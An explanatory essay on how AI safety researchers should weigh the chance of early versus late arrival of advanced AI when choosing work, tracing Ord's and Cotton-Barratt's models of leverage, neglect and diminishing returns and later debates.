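# Whether AI safety researchers should act as if short timelines are likely

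## What acting as if AI will come soon means

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophe, either because people misuse them or because the systems work towards goals their makers didn't intend. Much of the field prepares for systems that don't exist yet, such as AI that could do all of AI research without human help, or that could take control of the world from humanity. Nobody knows when such systems will arrive, but the date matters a great deal when choosing what to work on. A project that needs ten years is worth little if they arrive in two, and a rushed project may be a poor use of a career if they arrive in twenty.

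Some people in the field argue that researchers should give early AI arrival dates more weight in their plans than their likelihood alone would justify. The usual reason is that if AI arrives early, few people will have worked on AI safety, so each person's work matters more. This is a claim about how to act, so someone can accept it and still think that AI will probably arrive late.

The choices at stake are mostly familiar. Trevor Levin, in the newsletter Multiplier in mid-2026, gives the example of someone choosing between a two-year master's degree in public policy and an entry-level policy job now. Researchers have to choose between fast and slow kinds of research. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) that early arrival favours making assumptions about what form AI will take, so that at least some cases have a solution, whereas a researcher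 who had decades could look for a more comprehensive one. Organisers can spend their time on recruiting, which produces results years later, or on direct work on the problem itself.

Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill give further examples in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Outreach to high-school and college students looks much less valuable if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or 2045. The same goes for backing candidates for state office, who need years to reach more influential posts. Detailed plans for reducing risk with today's techniques are most valuable if the date is early. Plenty of work is useful across a range of dates, though. Direct work aimed at short timelines also builds a research community that can turn to other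 problems if AI takes longer.

### Timelines as probabilities

A person's AI timelines are their probabilities for when AI of a stated level will arrive. Forecasters use different levels, so two people who name the same year may be forecasting different events. Taylor and MacAskill mean full automation of AI research and development. Cotton-Barratt meant roughly human-level general intelligence. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), prefers "transformative AI", which is AI powerful enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the global rate of technological progress. He chose that threshold because plans that produce results after it are likely to suffer serious disruption.

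A single year also leaves out most of what a forecaster thinks. Ord gives the example of a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year was 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of such AI arriving by then. His median was 2030, and the middle 80% of his probability ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Divided by US presidential terms, the forecast gave 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later. Someone who planned only for the next term because it was the most likely would be ignoring 65% of the probability. Forecasts have changed since March 2026, but they are still too spread out for a single year to summarize.

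The phrase "short timelines" has changed meaning. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt used "soon" for the next two decades and "later" for the five or so decades after that. He called the boundary somewhat arbitrary and put it where he thought the sensible strategies would start to differ. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recalled in April 2025 that before ChatGPT, proponents of short timelines argued that there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI in perhaps 10 or 20 years, while their opponents saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30.

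In 2026, "short" means about one to five years. Taylor and MacAskill's short scenario ends with 2027, less than two years after they published it, and Levin gives his extra weight to the years before 2029. The medium scenario in the Forethought note is 2035, the last year Cotton-Barratt counted as "soon". So an argument from 2015 about short timelines can't be applied unchanged now. Researchers with twenty years could finish a doctorate and then do years of research, but two years is too short to finish the doctorate.

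### Likelihood, leverage and the choice between them

What a researcher should do depends on both credence and leverage. Credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim, here that AI will arrive at a given time. Leverage is how much good a given unit of work does if AI arrives then, leaving aside how likely that is. People often confuse these two with each other and with the decision itself.

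The standard way to combine probabilities and stakes comes from expected utility theory. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act. The entry's example is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If staying dry but carrying an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10, then taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the values are instead 4, 2 and 8, taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. The change in stakes reverses the advice, even though the chance of rain is still 60%.

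For work on AI safety, the states of the world are arrival dates in place of weather:

value of an action = sum over arrival dates of (probability of the date × difference the action makes if AI arrives then)

A possible arrival date counts toward the value of an action only if the action would make a difference to what happens if AI arrives then. If AI arriving next year would be a disaster that nobody could now prevent, that date adds nothing to the value of any action, however likely or terrible it is. A date on which things would go well without help adds nothing either. The rule in this form also treats the probabilities of the dates as fixed. That seems fair for a single researcher whose work barely moves the date, but a campaign to slow AI development would change the probabilities, so it needs a fuller calculation.

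Suppose a researcher gives 20% to early AI and 80% to late AI, and suppose a year of her work would do five times as much good in the early case. (The five is invented for the example.) Counting the good she does in the late case as one unit:

- early: 0.20 × 5 = 1.0
- late: 0.80 × 1 = 0.8

The early case supplies 1.0 of the total of 1.8, or about 56%. More than half of what she can expect to achieve therefore comes from a scenario that she still thinks is only 20% likely.

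If she has to pick between a project that helps only in the early case and one that helps only in the late case, the early project is worth more, 1.0 to 0.8, but the 56% is not the share of her week that she should spend on it. If every further hour is worth as much as the one before, she should spend all her hours on the early project. Dividing them makes sense only once extra hours on it start to add less.

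The figure does not determine whether she should study or work either. Suppose she would still be studying at the early date, and so contribute nothing in that case, but her degree would double her effect in the late case. Studying is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and starting work now is worth 1.8, so she should start now. If the degree multiplied her effect by 2.5, studying would be worth 2.0 and she should enrol, even though the early case still accounts for most of the value of starting now.

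### Believing it and acting as if

One common way to measure a credence is to ask what bet a person would take. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief, someone who is 75% confident that a restaurant is open should pay no more than 75 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is. Likewise, the researcher in the example should pay at most 20 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if AI comes early. Paying 56 cents would be a mistake, because the ticket still pays only one dollar even though her work does five times as much good in the early case.

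Philosophers draw a related distinction between believing something and accepting it for a practical purpose. In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, Bratman (1992) argued that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a proposition in one context but not in another, and that what a person accepts may differ from what she believes. In his best-known example, someone about to climb a ladder may believe it is stable but still not take this for granted until she has checked it, because a fall could be serious.

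Ord's Forethought essay describes a comparable case in which a mayor hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. It would be irresponsible for the mayor to carry on as if it will not erupt just because the experts also consider that outcome credible. The mayor does not need to think an eruption likely in order to prepare for one.

The weighting rule only partly resembles acceptance, because accepting something in this sense usually means treating it as settled, and under the rule the question stays open. The researcher who puts 56% of the weight on the early case still puts 44% on the late one, and that 44% should affect what she does. A 20% credence and a factor of five don't justify planning as if early arrival were certain, for example by spending all her savings and dropping every skill that takes more than a year to learn.

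Mixing up the two numbers can also lead her to count the same leverage twice. If she replaces her forecast with the 56% and multiplies by five again, the early case ends up with about 86% of the weight. The confusion also causes trouble in public. Cotton-Barratt worried that if work on early scenarios grew too large and conveyed confidence that AI was coming soon, it could look silly when the threat did not appear on schedule, which could make it harder to win attention for AI that comes later. He thought people could guard against this. An obvious precaution is for a researcher whose plans favor early scenarios to say "20%" when a minister or a journalist asks for her forecast.

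### Break-even leverage

How much more good must early work do before the early case deserves as much attention as the late one? Let p be the credence in early arrival and k the leverage ratio, the good a unit of work does in the early case divided by the good it does in the late case. The early case contributes p × k to the value of the work and the late case contributes (1 − p) × 1. Setting these equal and solving for k gives the break-even leverage:

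k = (1 − p) / p

| Credence in early AI | Break-even leverage | Weight on the early case if early work does five times as much good |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 36% |
| 20% | 4 | 56% |
| 35% | about 1.9 | 73% |
| 50% | 1 | 83% |

The more likely someone thinks it is that AI will come early, the smaller the advantage early work needs. At 10%, a person needs a strong argument that early work is nine times as valuable, while at 50% any advantage is enough. Two researchers can therefore agree about leverage and still favour different cases. If both think work does three times as much good if AI comes early, the one with a 20% credence in early arrival should favour the late case and the one with 35% should favour the early case. If work does more good when AI comes late, k is below 1, and someone who thinks early and late arrival equally likely should lean late.

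The credence p and the leverage figure k have to be based on the same definition of "early", or combining them gives a meaningless number. Widening "early" from two years to ten raises p and probably lowers k, since more people will have joined the field after ten years than after two.

### Why neglect might raise leverage

The argument for a high k starts with who will be able to help. If AI arrives in two years, the people who can do anything about its risks will mostly be those already working on them, plus a few who can switch quickly. If it arrives in twenty, today's students will have time to train and governments will have time to take an interest. Cotton-Barratt wrote that many people will be in a position to work on late risks, "but only we are in a position to mitigate early risks". A year of work today is therefore a much larger share of all the work anyone will ever do on early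 risks than of all the work on late ones.

Contributing a larger share of the effort does not by itself mean doing more good. The argument also needs diminishing returns, meaning that each extra unit of work adds less than the one before. That is plausible in research, where the first people into a field can take up the most promising problems. If the hundredth researcher added as much as the first, the size of the field would not affect how much one more person could achieve, and neglect would give no reason to favour early dates. In *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) asked other people in the field to help him weigh the question. Neglect was his example of a reason to lean early, and he said he was very unsure which considerations mattered most.

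Other factors also affect leverage. Levin observes in Multiplier that people can aim their efforts more precisely if AI comes soon, because they probably know which companies and countries will build it, with what general techniques and under which political leaders. But Taylor and MacAskill point out that a later arrival gives the field more time to build up its money, staff and understanding before the critical period, and some projects cannot work without that time.

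Neglect is thus one of several inputs to k. The expected-value rule doesn't determine how much neglect affects k, which depends on how steeply the returns to extra work fall and how much work other people will have done by each date.

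## 2014 and 2015: the first models of early and late AI

In the mid-2010s, most people who worked on AI safety expected to have decades to prepare and had to decide what to do first. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) considered this question for existential risks in general (threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects), with AI as his main example. He advised people to build skills, money and influence first and leave most research on specific risks for later. The following year Cotton-Barratt, who also wrote for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied that nobody knew when advanced AI would arrive, and that this was a reason to do more of the research straight away. He built two models to quantify the argument, and they produced opposite results.

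### Ord's case for waiting

Ord's main reason to wait was nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help against it. He imagined someone who spends a decade on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She might later find that AI was not the most pressing risk, that she had worked on the wrong part of it, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. If she had started closer to the time of the threat, she would have had a better idea of what was needed.

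He also listed four reasons to start early. One is course setting, which means checking whether the field is heading in the wrong direction and redirecting it if so. A correction in the first year improves every year after it. Another is self-improvement, meaning lasting gains in ability from things like a degree, better time management or a better-run organisation. People who will eventually make these gains should make them early, so they have longer to use them.

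Growth means using work now to produce more work later. Ord thought that money in a bank or the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, while recruiting could enlarge a movement by more than 10% a year until the people most likely to join had joined. He thought an early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Over 25 years, one hour becomes about 11 if the movement grows by 10% a year, and close to a hundred if it grows by about 20%. He warned that a movement that grows too quickly may lose its values or fall apart.

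The last reason to start early is serial depth, the number of steps that have to happen one after another. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper until the ninth is there, however many builders there are. If safety research has the same structure, a field that waits until the final few years can't catch up by hiring. Ord was less certain of this reason than of any other on his list. The business examples he knew of suggested lead times of a couple of years at most, which is a weak reason to start thirty years ahead.

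After weighing these against each other, he advised that the decade from 2014 should go first to building general resources such as money, advocates or political influence, along with course setting, self-improvement and growth. Nearsightedness does little harm to general resources, because people can turn them to whatever proves most important. He thought most research on specific risks should come in the decades after. He expected the best career advice to change on the same schedule, from movement building or course setting, to accumulating flexible resources, to specialist technical work.

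The schedule relied on a forecast that Ord took from a survey, which Müller and Bostrom later reported in full in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In 2012 and 2013 they asked four groups of experts when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", defined as AI able to match or beat an ordinary person in most professions. The median date for a 50% chance was 2040 among all 170 respondents, and 2050 among the 29 who replied from a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors. Ord concluded that most of the risk from AI was about 25 to 35 years away.

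At that distance, Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He thought it equally plausible that work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. If both comparisons are with specific research done later, an hour of growth work in 2014 would have been worth more than a hundred hours of specific research that year. Ord did not multiply the two figures, and he gave no calculation for either.

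But a 50% date leaves out the early part of the distribution. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median date of 2022 for a 10% chance, only eight years after Ord's essay. If AI had arrived then, his decade of growth and course setting would still have been under way, and most of the specific research would not have started.

Ord did think some early research was worthwhile because it could show whether a risk was credible, win the subject academic respect, and give donors and recruits something concrete to support, but he valued these effects more than the findings. A reader who commented on the essay that July thought this undervalued early research, because people learn things from trying to solve a problem that they would not learn from years of planning. Another reader made the neglect argument two days after the date on Ord's essay, pointing out that if AI might arrive in 10 years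 or in 50, and most safety research will happen after the first 20, then someone working now would do a larger share of the total in the 10-year case.

### Uncertainty about the date

Cotton-Barratt accepted that Ord's considerations mostly favour building capacity first, but argued that uncertainty about the date adds two reasons against this. First, slow preparations may be wasted if another catastrophe happens first or unforeseen events ruin them, so benefits that arrive decades from now deserve some discount. Second, early AI is neglected, so direct work on it may be worth more than one would expect from its probability alone.

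Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already made a version of this argument together in August 2014, when they considered how quickly AI might go from roughly human level to far beyond it. In a slow takeoff, lasting years or decades, they expected concern to spread through society and the total amount of safety work to grow, perhaps by a factor of hundreds. In a fast takeoff, lasting months or less, most of the available safety work would be what researchers had done beforehand. They concluded that safety research should generally concentrate on the fast case, even for people who hope for a slow one.

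Cotton-Barratt and Ord also set a limit on this reasoning, and the same limit applies to early and late AI. A technical researcher can reasonably plan for a fast takeoff, because her work matters most in that case, but someone choosing the strategy of a whole field can't, because the choice may affect how likely a fast takeoff is. Their example was neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. It would probably be hard to understand and control, so anyone who assumed a fast takeoff would oppose it. But an opaque system may also be worse at rapidly improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. A slow takeoff looked so much better to them that they thought people might do well to prefer the neuromorphic approach.

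Ord had used nearsightedness to compare research done now with research done later, and concluded that research should wait. Cotton-Barratt instead used it to compare current research on early AI with current research on late AI. People have a better idea of what would help if AI comes within twenty years than if it comes in fifty, so today's research is more likely to be relevant if AI comes early.

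### Why one more researcher might add 1/x

To estimate how much neglect matters, Cotton-Barratt needed to know how quickly the returns to extra work fall. He had proposed an answer in an earlier essay, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, for problems that people need to solve only once and whose difficulty they can barely guess.

Suppose a problem stays unsolved until people have put in a fixed amount of work, called its difficulty, and is then completely solved. People can estimate the difficulty fairly well for some tasks, such as giving a laptop to every child. For others, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values, they may not even know its order of magnitude. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for this kind of ignorance was that no tenfold range of difficulty should contain more than 30% of the probability. The simplest such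 distribution gives the same probability to every tenfold range between the lowest and highest plausible difficulties.

Let x be the total work that people will have done by the time they need the solution. Their chance of success is the share of the plausible range that x has covered, measured on a logarithmic scale:

chance of success = ln(x / lowest) / ln(highest / lowest)

The gain from one more unit of work is the slope of that curve:

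gain = 1 / (x × ln(highest / lowest))

The second term in the bottom line does not depend on x, so the gain is proportional to 1/x.

For example, suppose the difficulty is between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, with a 25% chance that it falls in each of the four tenfold ranges. A field that does 100 researcher-years of work before the deadline has a 25% chance of success, and one more researcher-year adds about 0.11 percentage points. A field that does 1,000 has a 50% chance, and one more researcher-year adds about 0.011 points. The larger field is more likely to succeed, but an extra researcher-year adds ten times as much to the smaller field's chance.

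The shape and width of the distribution have little effect on this result. Cotton-Barratt also tried a Pareto distribution, a standard choice for someone who knows nothing about the scale of a problem except that past work hasn't solved it, and the gain was again a constant divided by x. If the plausible difficulty of one problem spans six orders of magnitude and another's spans three, the gains differ by only a factor of two. In a later essay in the same series, Cotton-Barratt found that the value of work on such problems breaks down into the benefit of a solution, a term for tractability, and one divided by the work done so far. This is close to the scale, tractability and neglectedness test that 80,000 Hours and GiveWell, two organisations that advise people on how to do good, were already using informally.

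The formula fails when the field's total work falls below the lowest plausible difficulty. Suppose making AI safe takes at least 1,000 researcher-years of predictable engineering, and the field will manage only 300 before an early arrival. Then one more researcher-year adds nothing in the early case, and the field's small size is a sign that the case is hopeless. People who apply the 1/x rule to early AI assume that the problem might be easy enough to solve in time.

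Some evidence from real fields of research, which contain many separate problems rather than one, supports logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt cited the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources behind them grow exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict. Approvals of new drugs in the United States show a similar pattern. But Cotton-Barratt also cited a paper by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with its total number of contributors. The relation was logarithmic in mature fields, but in new ones the number of first-rate contributors rose with the square root of the total, so returns fell more slowly. Cotton-Barratt was unsure how well a count of contributors measures progress, but AI safety in 2015 was clearly a new field.

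### The direct-work model

Cotton-Barratt's first model compares a little extra work aimed at early AI, written S for soon, with a little extra work aimed at late AI, written L. Early AI arrives within twenty years of 2015 and late AI in the fifty years after that. He left out the possibility that AI takes longer still, because current work would probably matter less in that case. The value of extra work on either scenario is the probability that the scenario happens multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves the problem. With logarithmic returns, this gives:

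v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)]

- v is the expected value of one extra unit of work now.
- p is the probability of the scenario.
- n is the relevance that work done now will turn out to have, after allowing for nearsightedness.
- r is the total relevant work, past and future, that people will have done by the time AI arrives in that scenario.

The r terms are inverted because the gain from one more unit of work is 1/r. If people will do ten times as much work on late AI as on early AI, each unit of work on late AI adds a tenth as much.

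Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute to estimate each ratio. Eight of them estimated the probabilities after a discussion. For each of the other ratios, he had five estimates made without a discussion. The last row of the table is from his second model.

| Ratio | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of early AI to late AI, p(S)/p(L) | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
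| Relevance of present work, n(S)/n(L) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total work on late AI to early AI, r(L)/r(S) | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Past work on late AI to early AI, h(L)/h(S) | 1 | 3 | 10 |

With the median estimates, the direct-work model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. This means that extra work aimed at early AI is worth about three times as much as extra work aimed at late AI, even though the researchers thought late AI was four to five times as likely.

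A probability ratio of 0.22 corresponds to a credence of about 18% in early AI, given that AI arrives within the seventy years. The break-even leverage is then about 4.5, meaning that early work has to do that many times as much good to deserve equal attention. The other two ratios multiply to a leverage of 15. Most of that comes from the size of the future field, and nearsightedness contributes only a factor of 1.5.

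### The growth model

The direct-work model assumes that extra work now has no effect on how much work other people do. Cotton-Barratt called this assumption particularly questionable, and the model also leaves out the growth that Ord had recommended working on. So Cotton-Barratt built a second model at the opposite extreme, in which the total work on each problem grows exponentially until AI arrives, and raising the total by 1% today keeps it 1% higher from then on.

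Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have done 100 researcher-years of work on a problem and the total doubles every five years. Someone now adds one researcher-year.

| Total researcher-years by the time AI arrives | AI arrives in 10 years | AI arrives in 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Without the extra year | 400 | 25,600 |
| With it, if it has no effect on other people's work | 401 | 25,601 |
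| With it, if the total stays 1% higher | 404 | 25,856 |

If the extra year has no effect on other people, it raises the total by 0.25% in the early case and 0.004% in the late one. If it contributes to the field's growth, it raises the total by 1% in both. Under logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same chance of success whatever the total is, so the date no longer matters. Each unit of work is worth a 64th as much in the late case because the field is 64 times as large, but the extra year has also led to 64 times as many additional units.

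What still matters is how large a percentage one unit of work adds today, which depends on how much people have already done. Writing h for the work done so far, the growth model is:

v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [h(L)/h(S)]

The median estimate was that people had done three times as much work on late AI as on early AI. The model therefore values work on early AI at 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times work on late AI, which makes work on late AI worth about one and a half times as much. Early AI has a leverage of 3 because it has had less attention, but it would need 4.5 for the two to be worth the same.

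In the direct-work model, the many people who may work on late AI are a reason against working on it now, because they will make today's contribution a tiny part of the whole. This doesn't hold in the growth model, because today's contribution will have brought some of those people into the field.

Which model fits better probably depends on the project. A researcher who finds a flaw in one proposed way of containing AI may attract few others to the field, while one who writes the first textbook on the subject may attract many. Even for the textbook, the growth model is biased towards late AI, because it assumes that the field grows exponentially until the deadline, however distant. Ord expected growth to level off once the easiest people to recruit had joined. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that the assumption was unrealistic and created this bias. He also treated work on the two problems as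 independent, and wasn't sure which of them that favoured. A reader in an online discussion of the report *Allocating risk mitigation across time* suggested that funding research on early AI could create an environment that also produces more and better research on late AI.

Cotton-Barratt thought the truth would lie somewhere between the two models, with elements of both. Using the medians, that puts the ratio between 0.66 and 3.3, a range that includes equal value. He did think the models supported one part of Ord's advice, that people working on late AI should aim to attract attention and more work, because that is mainly how their work is useful.

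### Changing the probabilities

The ratio of 0.22 came from eight people at one institute. The direct-work model favours early AI if one's credence in early AI is above about 6%, and the growth model favours it above 25%. The Oxford median of 18% falls between these thresholds, so the models gave different results.

The survey that Ord had used implies a higher figure. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave median dates of 2022, 2040 and 2075 for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence. Linear interpolation between those dates puts about 36% of the probability in the twenty years from 2015 and a little over 50% in the following fifty, a ratio of about 0.7. The most-cited authors gave 2024, 2050 and 2070, a ratio of about 0.4. The direct-work model gives about 10 with the first ratio and 6 with the second, while the growth model gives about 2 and 1.2. So if Cotton-Barratt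 had used the survey's probabilities and kept his other medians, both models would have favoured early AI.

That is a crude way to read the survey, since combining the median answers to three questions doesn't produce any one person's forecast. Also, only 31% of the people invited replied, and about two-thirds of the respondents had attended conferences that Müller, Bostrom or both had organised or hosted. The medians exclude answers of "never", which one respondent in six gave for the 90% date. The Oxford researchers may have had good reasons to expect AI later than the survey's respondents did, but a modest difference of opinion about this input is enough to change the advice.

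### Changing the other estimates

In the direct-work model, multiplying the lowest estimates gives 0.17 × 0.5 × 1.4, or about 0.12, which means late AI deserves about eight times as much weight per unit of work as early AI. Multiplying the highest estimates gives 1.7 × 3 × 30 = 153, which means early AI deserves 153 times as much weight as late AI. The growth model's range is 0.17 to 17.

Those extremes exaggerate the disagreement, because probably nobody held every low estimate or every high one. A milder test pairs each of the five estimates of relevance with each of the five estimates of total work, keeping the probability ratio at 0.22. Of the 25 combinations, 19 favour early AI. Five of the six exceptions use one researcher's estimate that people would do only 1.4 times as much work on late AI as on early AI. At that figure, neglect adds little to the case for early AI, and none of the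 estimates of relevance is high enough to make up for early AI's lower probability. In the growth model, two of the five estimates of past work favour early AI.

So the direct-work result is fairly robust as long as the future field will be several times larger. With the other medians unchanged, the result holds only if the field does a little over three times as much work on late AI as on early AI. Strictly, the model should use the average of 1/r in each scenario, not 1 divided by the average of r. The difference matters when people are unsure how large the field will become, a point that critics developed between 2019 and 2022.

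### Changing how fast returns fall

Cotton-Barratt closed his report with a warning that the assumption of logarithmic returns was doing "quite a bit of work". It is possible to say how much. Suppose the gain from one more unit of work falls as x to the power −a, where x is again the total work. Logarithmic returns are the case a = 1. If a is 0, returns don't diminish at all. With ten times as much work on late AI, the direct-work model becomes:

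v(S)/v(L) = 0.22 × 1.5 × 10^a

This equals 1 when a is about 0.48. Below that, the direct-work model favours late AI.

The growth model also changes if returns fall more slowly. Adding 1% to a large field then does more good than adding 1% to a small one, so the model's ratio has to be multiplied by 10^(a − 1).

| How the gain from extra work falls | Direct-work model | Growth model |
|---|---|---|
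| It doesn't fall (a = 0) | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Square-root returns (a = 0.5) | 1.04 | 0.21 |
| Logarithmic returns (a = 1) | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Faster than logarithmic (a = 1.5) | 10.4 | 2.1 |

Wagner-Döbler had found square-root returns in new fields. If AI safety also had square-root returns in 2015, the direct-work model would favour early and late AI almost equally and the growth model would favour late AI by nearly five to one, so the Oxford medians would no longer support a focus on early AI.

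It is hard to know how much weight to give this, because Wagner-Döbler was counting people across whole fields, while the logarithmic rule for AI safety comes from ignorance about the difficulty of a single problem. The two need not agree. Cotton-Barratt expected the rule to break down at the very start of a field, where he thought returns might be higher than it predicts. Neither he nor his colleagues had measured how returns fall in AI safety, so the conclusion that early AI deserved more work depended on a number derived from a general argument.

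Cotton-Barratt said he would hesitate to take the models' output at face value, and that swapping one colleague's estimates for another's could turn a definite preference for work on early AI into a definite preference for work on late AI. He was most confident that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude. If so, a very good opportunity to work on either is usually worth more than a typical opportunity to work on the other, and a researcher with one unusually good job offer should probably give the offer more weight than the models. He also thought the results weakly suggested doing more work on early AI.

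He also called for better estimates. A project abstract on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds AI safety research, described a plan to produce them for a similar model. The project would take the probabilities from existing forecasts and measure nearsightedness by checking how well people in the past had predicted what would help against coming problems. Of the model's leverage terms, nearsightedness is probably the easier to study this way, because there are plenty of old plans to check but no similar record for the size of the future field.

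### Working on something that may not happen

A reader in the online discussion of the report *Allocating risk mitigation across time* asked what work on early AI would consist of. The reply suggested studying the designs most likely to lead to AI, developing ways to contain it, and collecting good data on human values in case machines could learn values easily. It acknowledged that all of this might turn out to be useless. Even twenty years ahead, it is hard to foresee which work will help. Nobody studying likely designs in 2015 could have examined the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Ord pointed out in his 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* that transformers did not exist even nine years earlier.

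Because the models were so uncertain, Cotton-Barratt also asked whether people would naturally put too much or too little effort into early AI. He thought they might put in too much because they like problems that are close and concrete, or too little because they hate being wrong and looking silly. Even if someone is correct to give early AI a 1% chance, it will probably not arrive, and people looking back with a better understanding will usually think the chance was far below 1%, perhaps effectively zero. It is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on work that will very probably look like a waste of time afterwards.

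He thought the fear of looking silly was probably the stronger influence, so the field was likely to neglect early AI unless it made a deliberate effort not to. This was a guess about psychology, and he gave no data on how researchers were dividing their time. The 1% was only an illustration, but it shows how much the direct-work model depends on people thinking early AI reasonably likely. At a credence of 1%, a leverage of 15 is far below the 99 that early work would need, and the model favours late AI by more than six to one. The researcher who would feel foolish in 2035 would therefore already have had a good reason in 2015 to work on late AI instead. At 18% she would still probably see no AI by 2035, but the same model would support her decision to work on early AI.

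## 2019 to 2022: objections to the simple neglect argument

Most of the leverage in Cotton-Barratt's direct-work model came from the estimate that people would do ten times as much work on late AI as on early AI. Between 2019 and 2022, people interested in AI safety challenged this idea, mostly in online discussions. Some doubted that the world would prepare so well for late AI. Others thought it mattered more who would build AI, or how close to its arrival the work was done.

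### When a priority sounds like a forecast

A 2019 discussion began with a critic's claim that incentives were pushing AI forecasts towards early dates. One participant agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but said that most of the people they knew with short timelines worked at non-profits. Another answered that non-profits and universities have incentives too, because more people want their advice if a new technology seems dangerous. There was also pressure towards later dates, because prominent AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun were saying that human-level AI was far away, and researchers who remembered earlier collapses in AI funding thought this was the more respectable view.

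The leverage argument also came up as a reason people might stress early dates. Someone who gives urgent possibilities extra weight when planning may seem to have distorted timelines, even if doing so is a rational response to uncertainty. For example, if a group spends most of its effort on AI that might arrive within ten years, outsiders may conclude that it thinks such AI is likely.

As Cotton-Barratt had warned, the field could then lose credibility if AI comes late. The researcher in the earlier example gave early AI a 20% chance, and her early project was worth 1.0 in expectation against 0.8 for her late one. Suppose her early project would also damage the field's credibility if AI came late, doing harm equal to a quarter of the good a year of her work would do in that case. The project would then be worth 1.0 − 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.8, the same as the late one. One researcher probably can't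 do that much damage, but a large organisation might, because a wrong prediction from it could make it harder for everyone else in the field to be taken seriously.

Some participants in 2019 expected public opinion to turn against AI and funding to collapse. Six years later, one of them wrote that they had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical effects, and that the people promoting AI in 2019 had been right that it was underrated. This is reassuring about the hype of 2019, but it is little evidence of what happens to a group's reputation when the date it predicted passes without the predicted event.

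Someone who keeps their technical reasons secret because those reasons might help others build AI sooner will find it harder to state the forecast separately from the priority. A participant suggested that such a person could still publish their probabilities and say roughly how much of the forecast depended on the secret reasons.

The discussion also distinguished how urgent a task is from how soon its result is needed. A task is urgent if it has to start soon to be finished on time. Suppose someone needs coffee in 15 minutes and bread in an hour. The coffee takes ten minutes, so it can wait for five, but the oven has to go on now for the bread to be ready. Similarly, a thirty-year research programme could be urgent for AI that is thirty years away, while a two-month project for AI that is five years away could wait.

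### Contacts at the companies

In November 2020, Kokotajlo asked whether he had more influence over early or late AI, and posted several answers himself. One was that safety-minded people knew the likely developers of early AI, and some already worked for them. If transformative AI arrived within seven years, he thought OpenAI had a 40% chance of building it, DeepMind 20% and everyone else 40%. If it took longer, he expected influence to move to larger companies and government projects, and from the West to Asia, where he knew fewer people.

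Professional connections give researchers leverage that doesn't depend on neglect. A researcher whose former colleagues work at the leading company can get a good idea adopted more easily than an equally able researcher who knows no one there.

One reader doubted that outsiders could tell which companies were ahead, since Facebook's system for choosing posts, for instance, might have been as advanced as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year. Kokotajlo roughly calculated whether Facebook could afford such a system. If two billion people each saw 500 posts a day, it would choose a trillion posts a day. An outside estimate put the cost of producing one token (a word or part of a word) with GPT-3 at $0.00006 or less. If choosing a post cost the same, the bill would be $60 million a day. Facebook's advertising revenue in 2019 was about $191 million a day, so it could have afforded a system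 as expensive to run as GPT-3, but not one ten times as expensive. Neither Kokotajlo nor the reader knew what system Facebook actually used.

The list of leading companies changed soon afterwards, when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. But the founders came from the circle Kokotajlo had in mind, so people with contacts at OpenAI in 2020 kept some of their access.

Another respondent questioned whether access would help, since a few concerned employees may be unable to stop AI or change its course if companies can make money from it and the technical pieces are public. The same respondent thought Kokotajlo was wrong to infer his own influence from that of the United States. One person's influence on AI can grow while the country's declines, just as a person's income can rise while the national economy shrinks. Kokotajlo answered that his ideas reached important people through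 a chain of acquaintances, and that this chain was shorter and had stronger links in the US. His argument is therefore much stronger for someone who works through existing contacts than for someone who hopes to solve a technical problem whose solution anyone could use.

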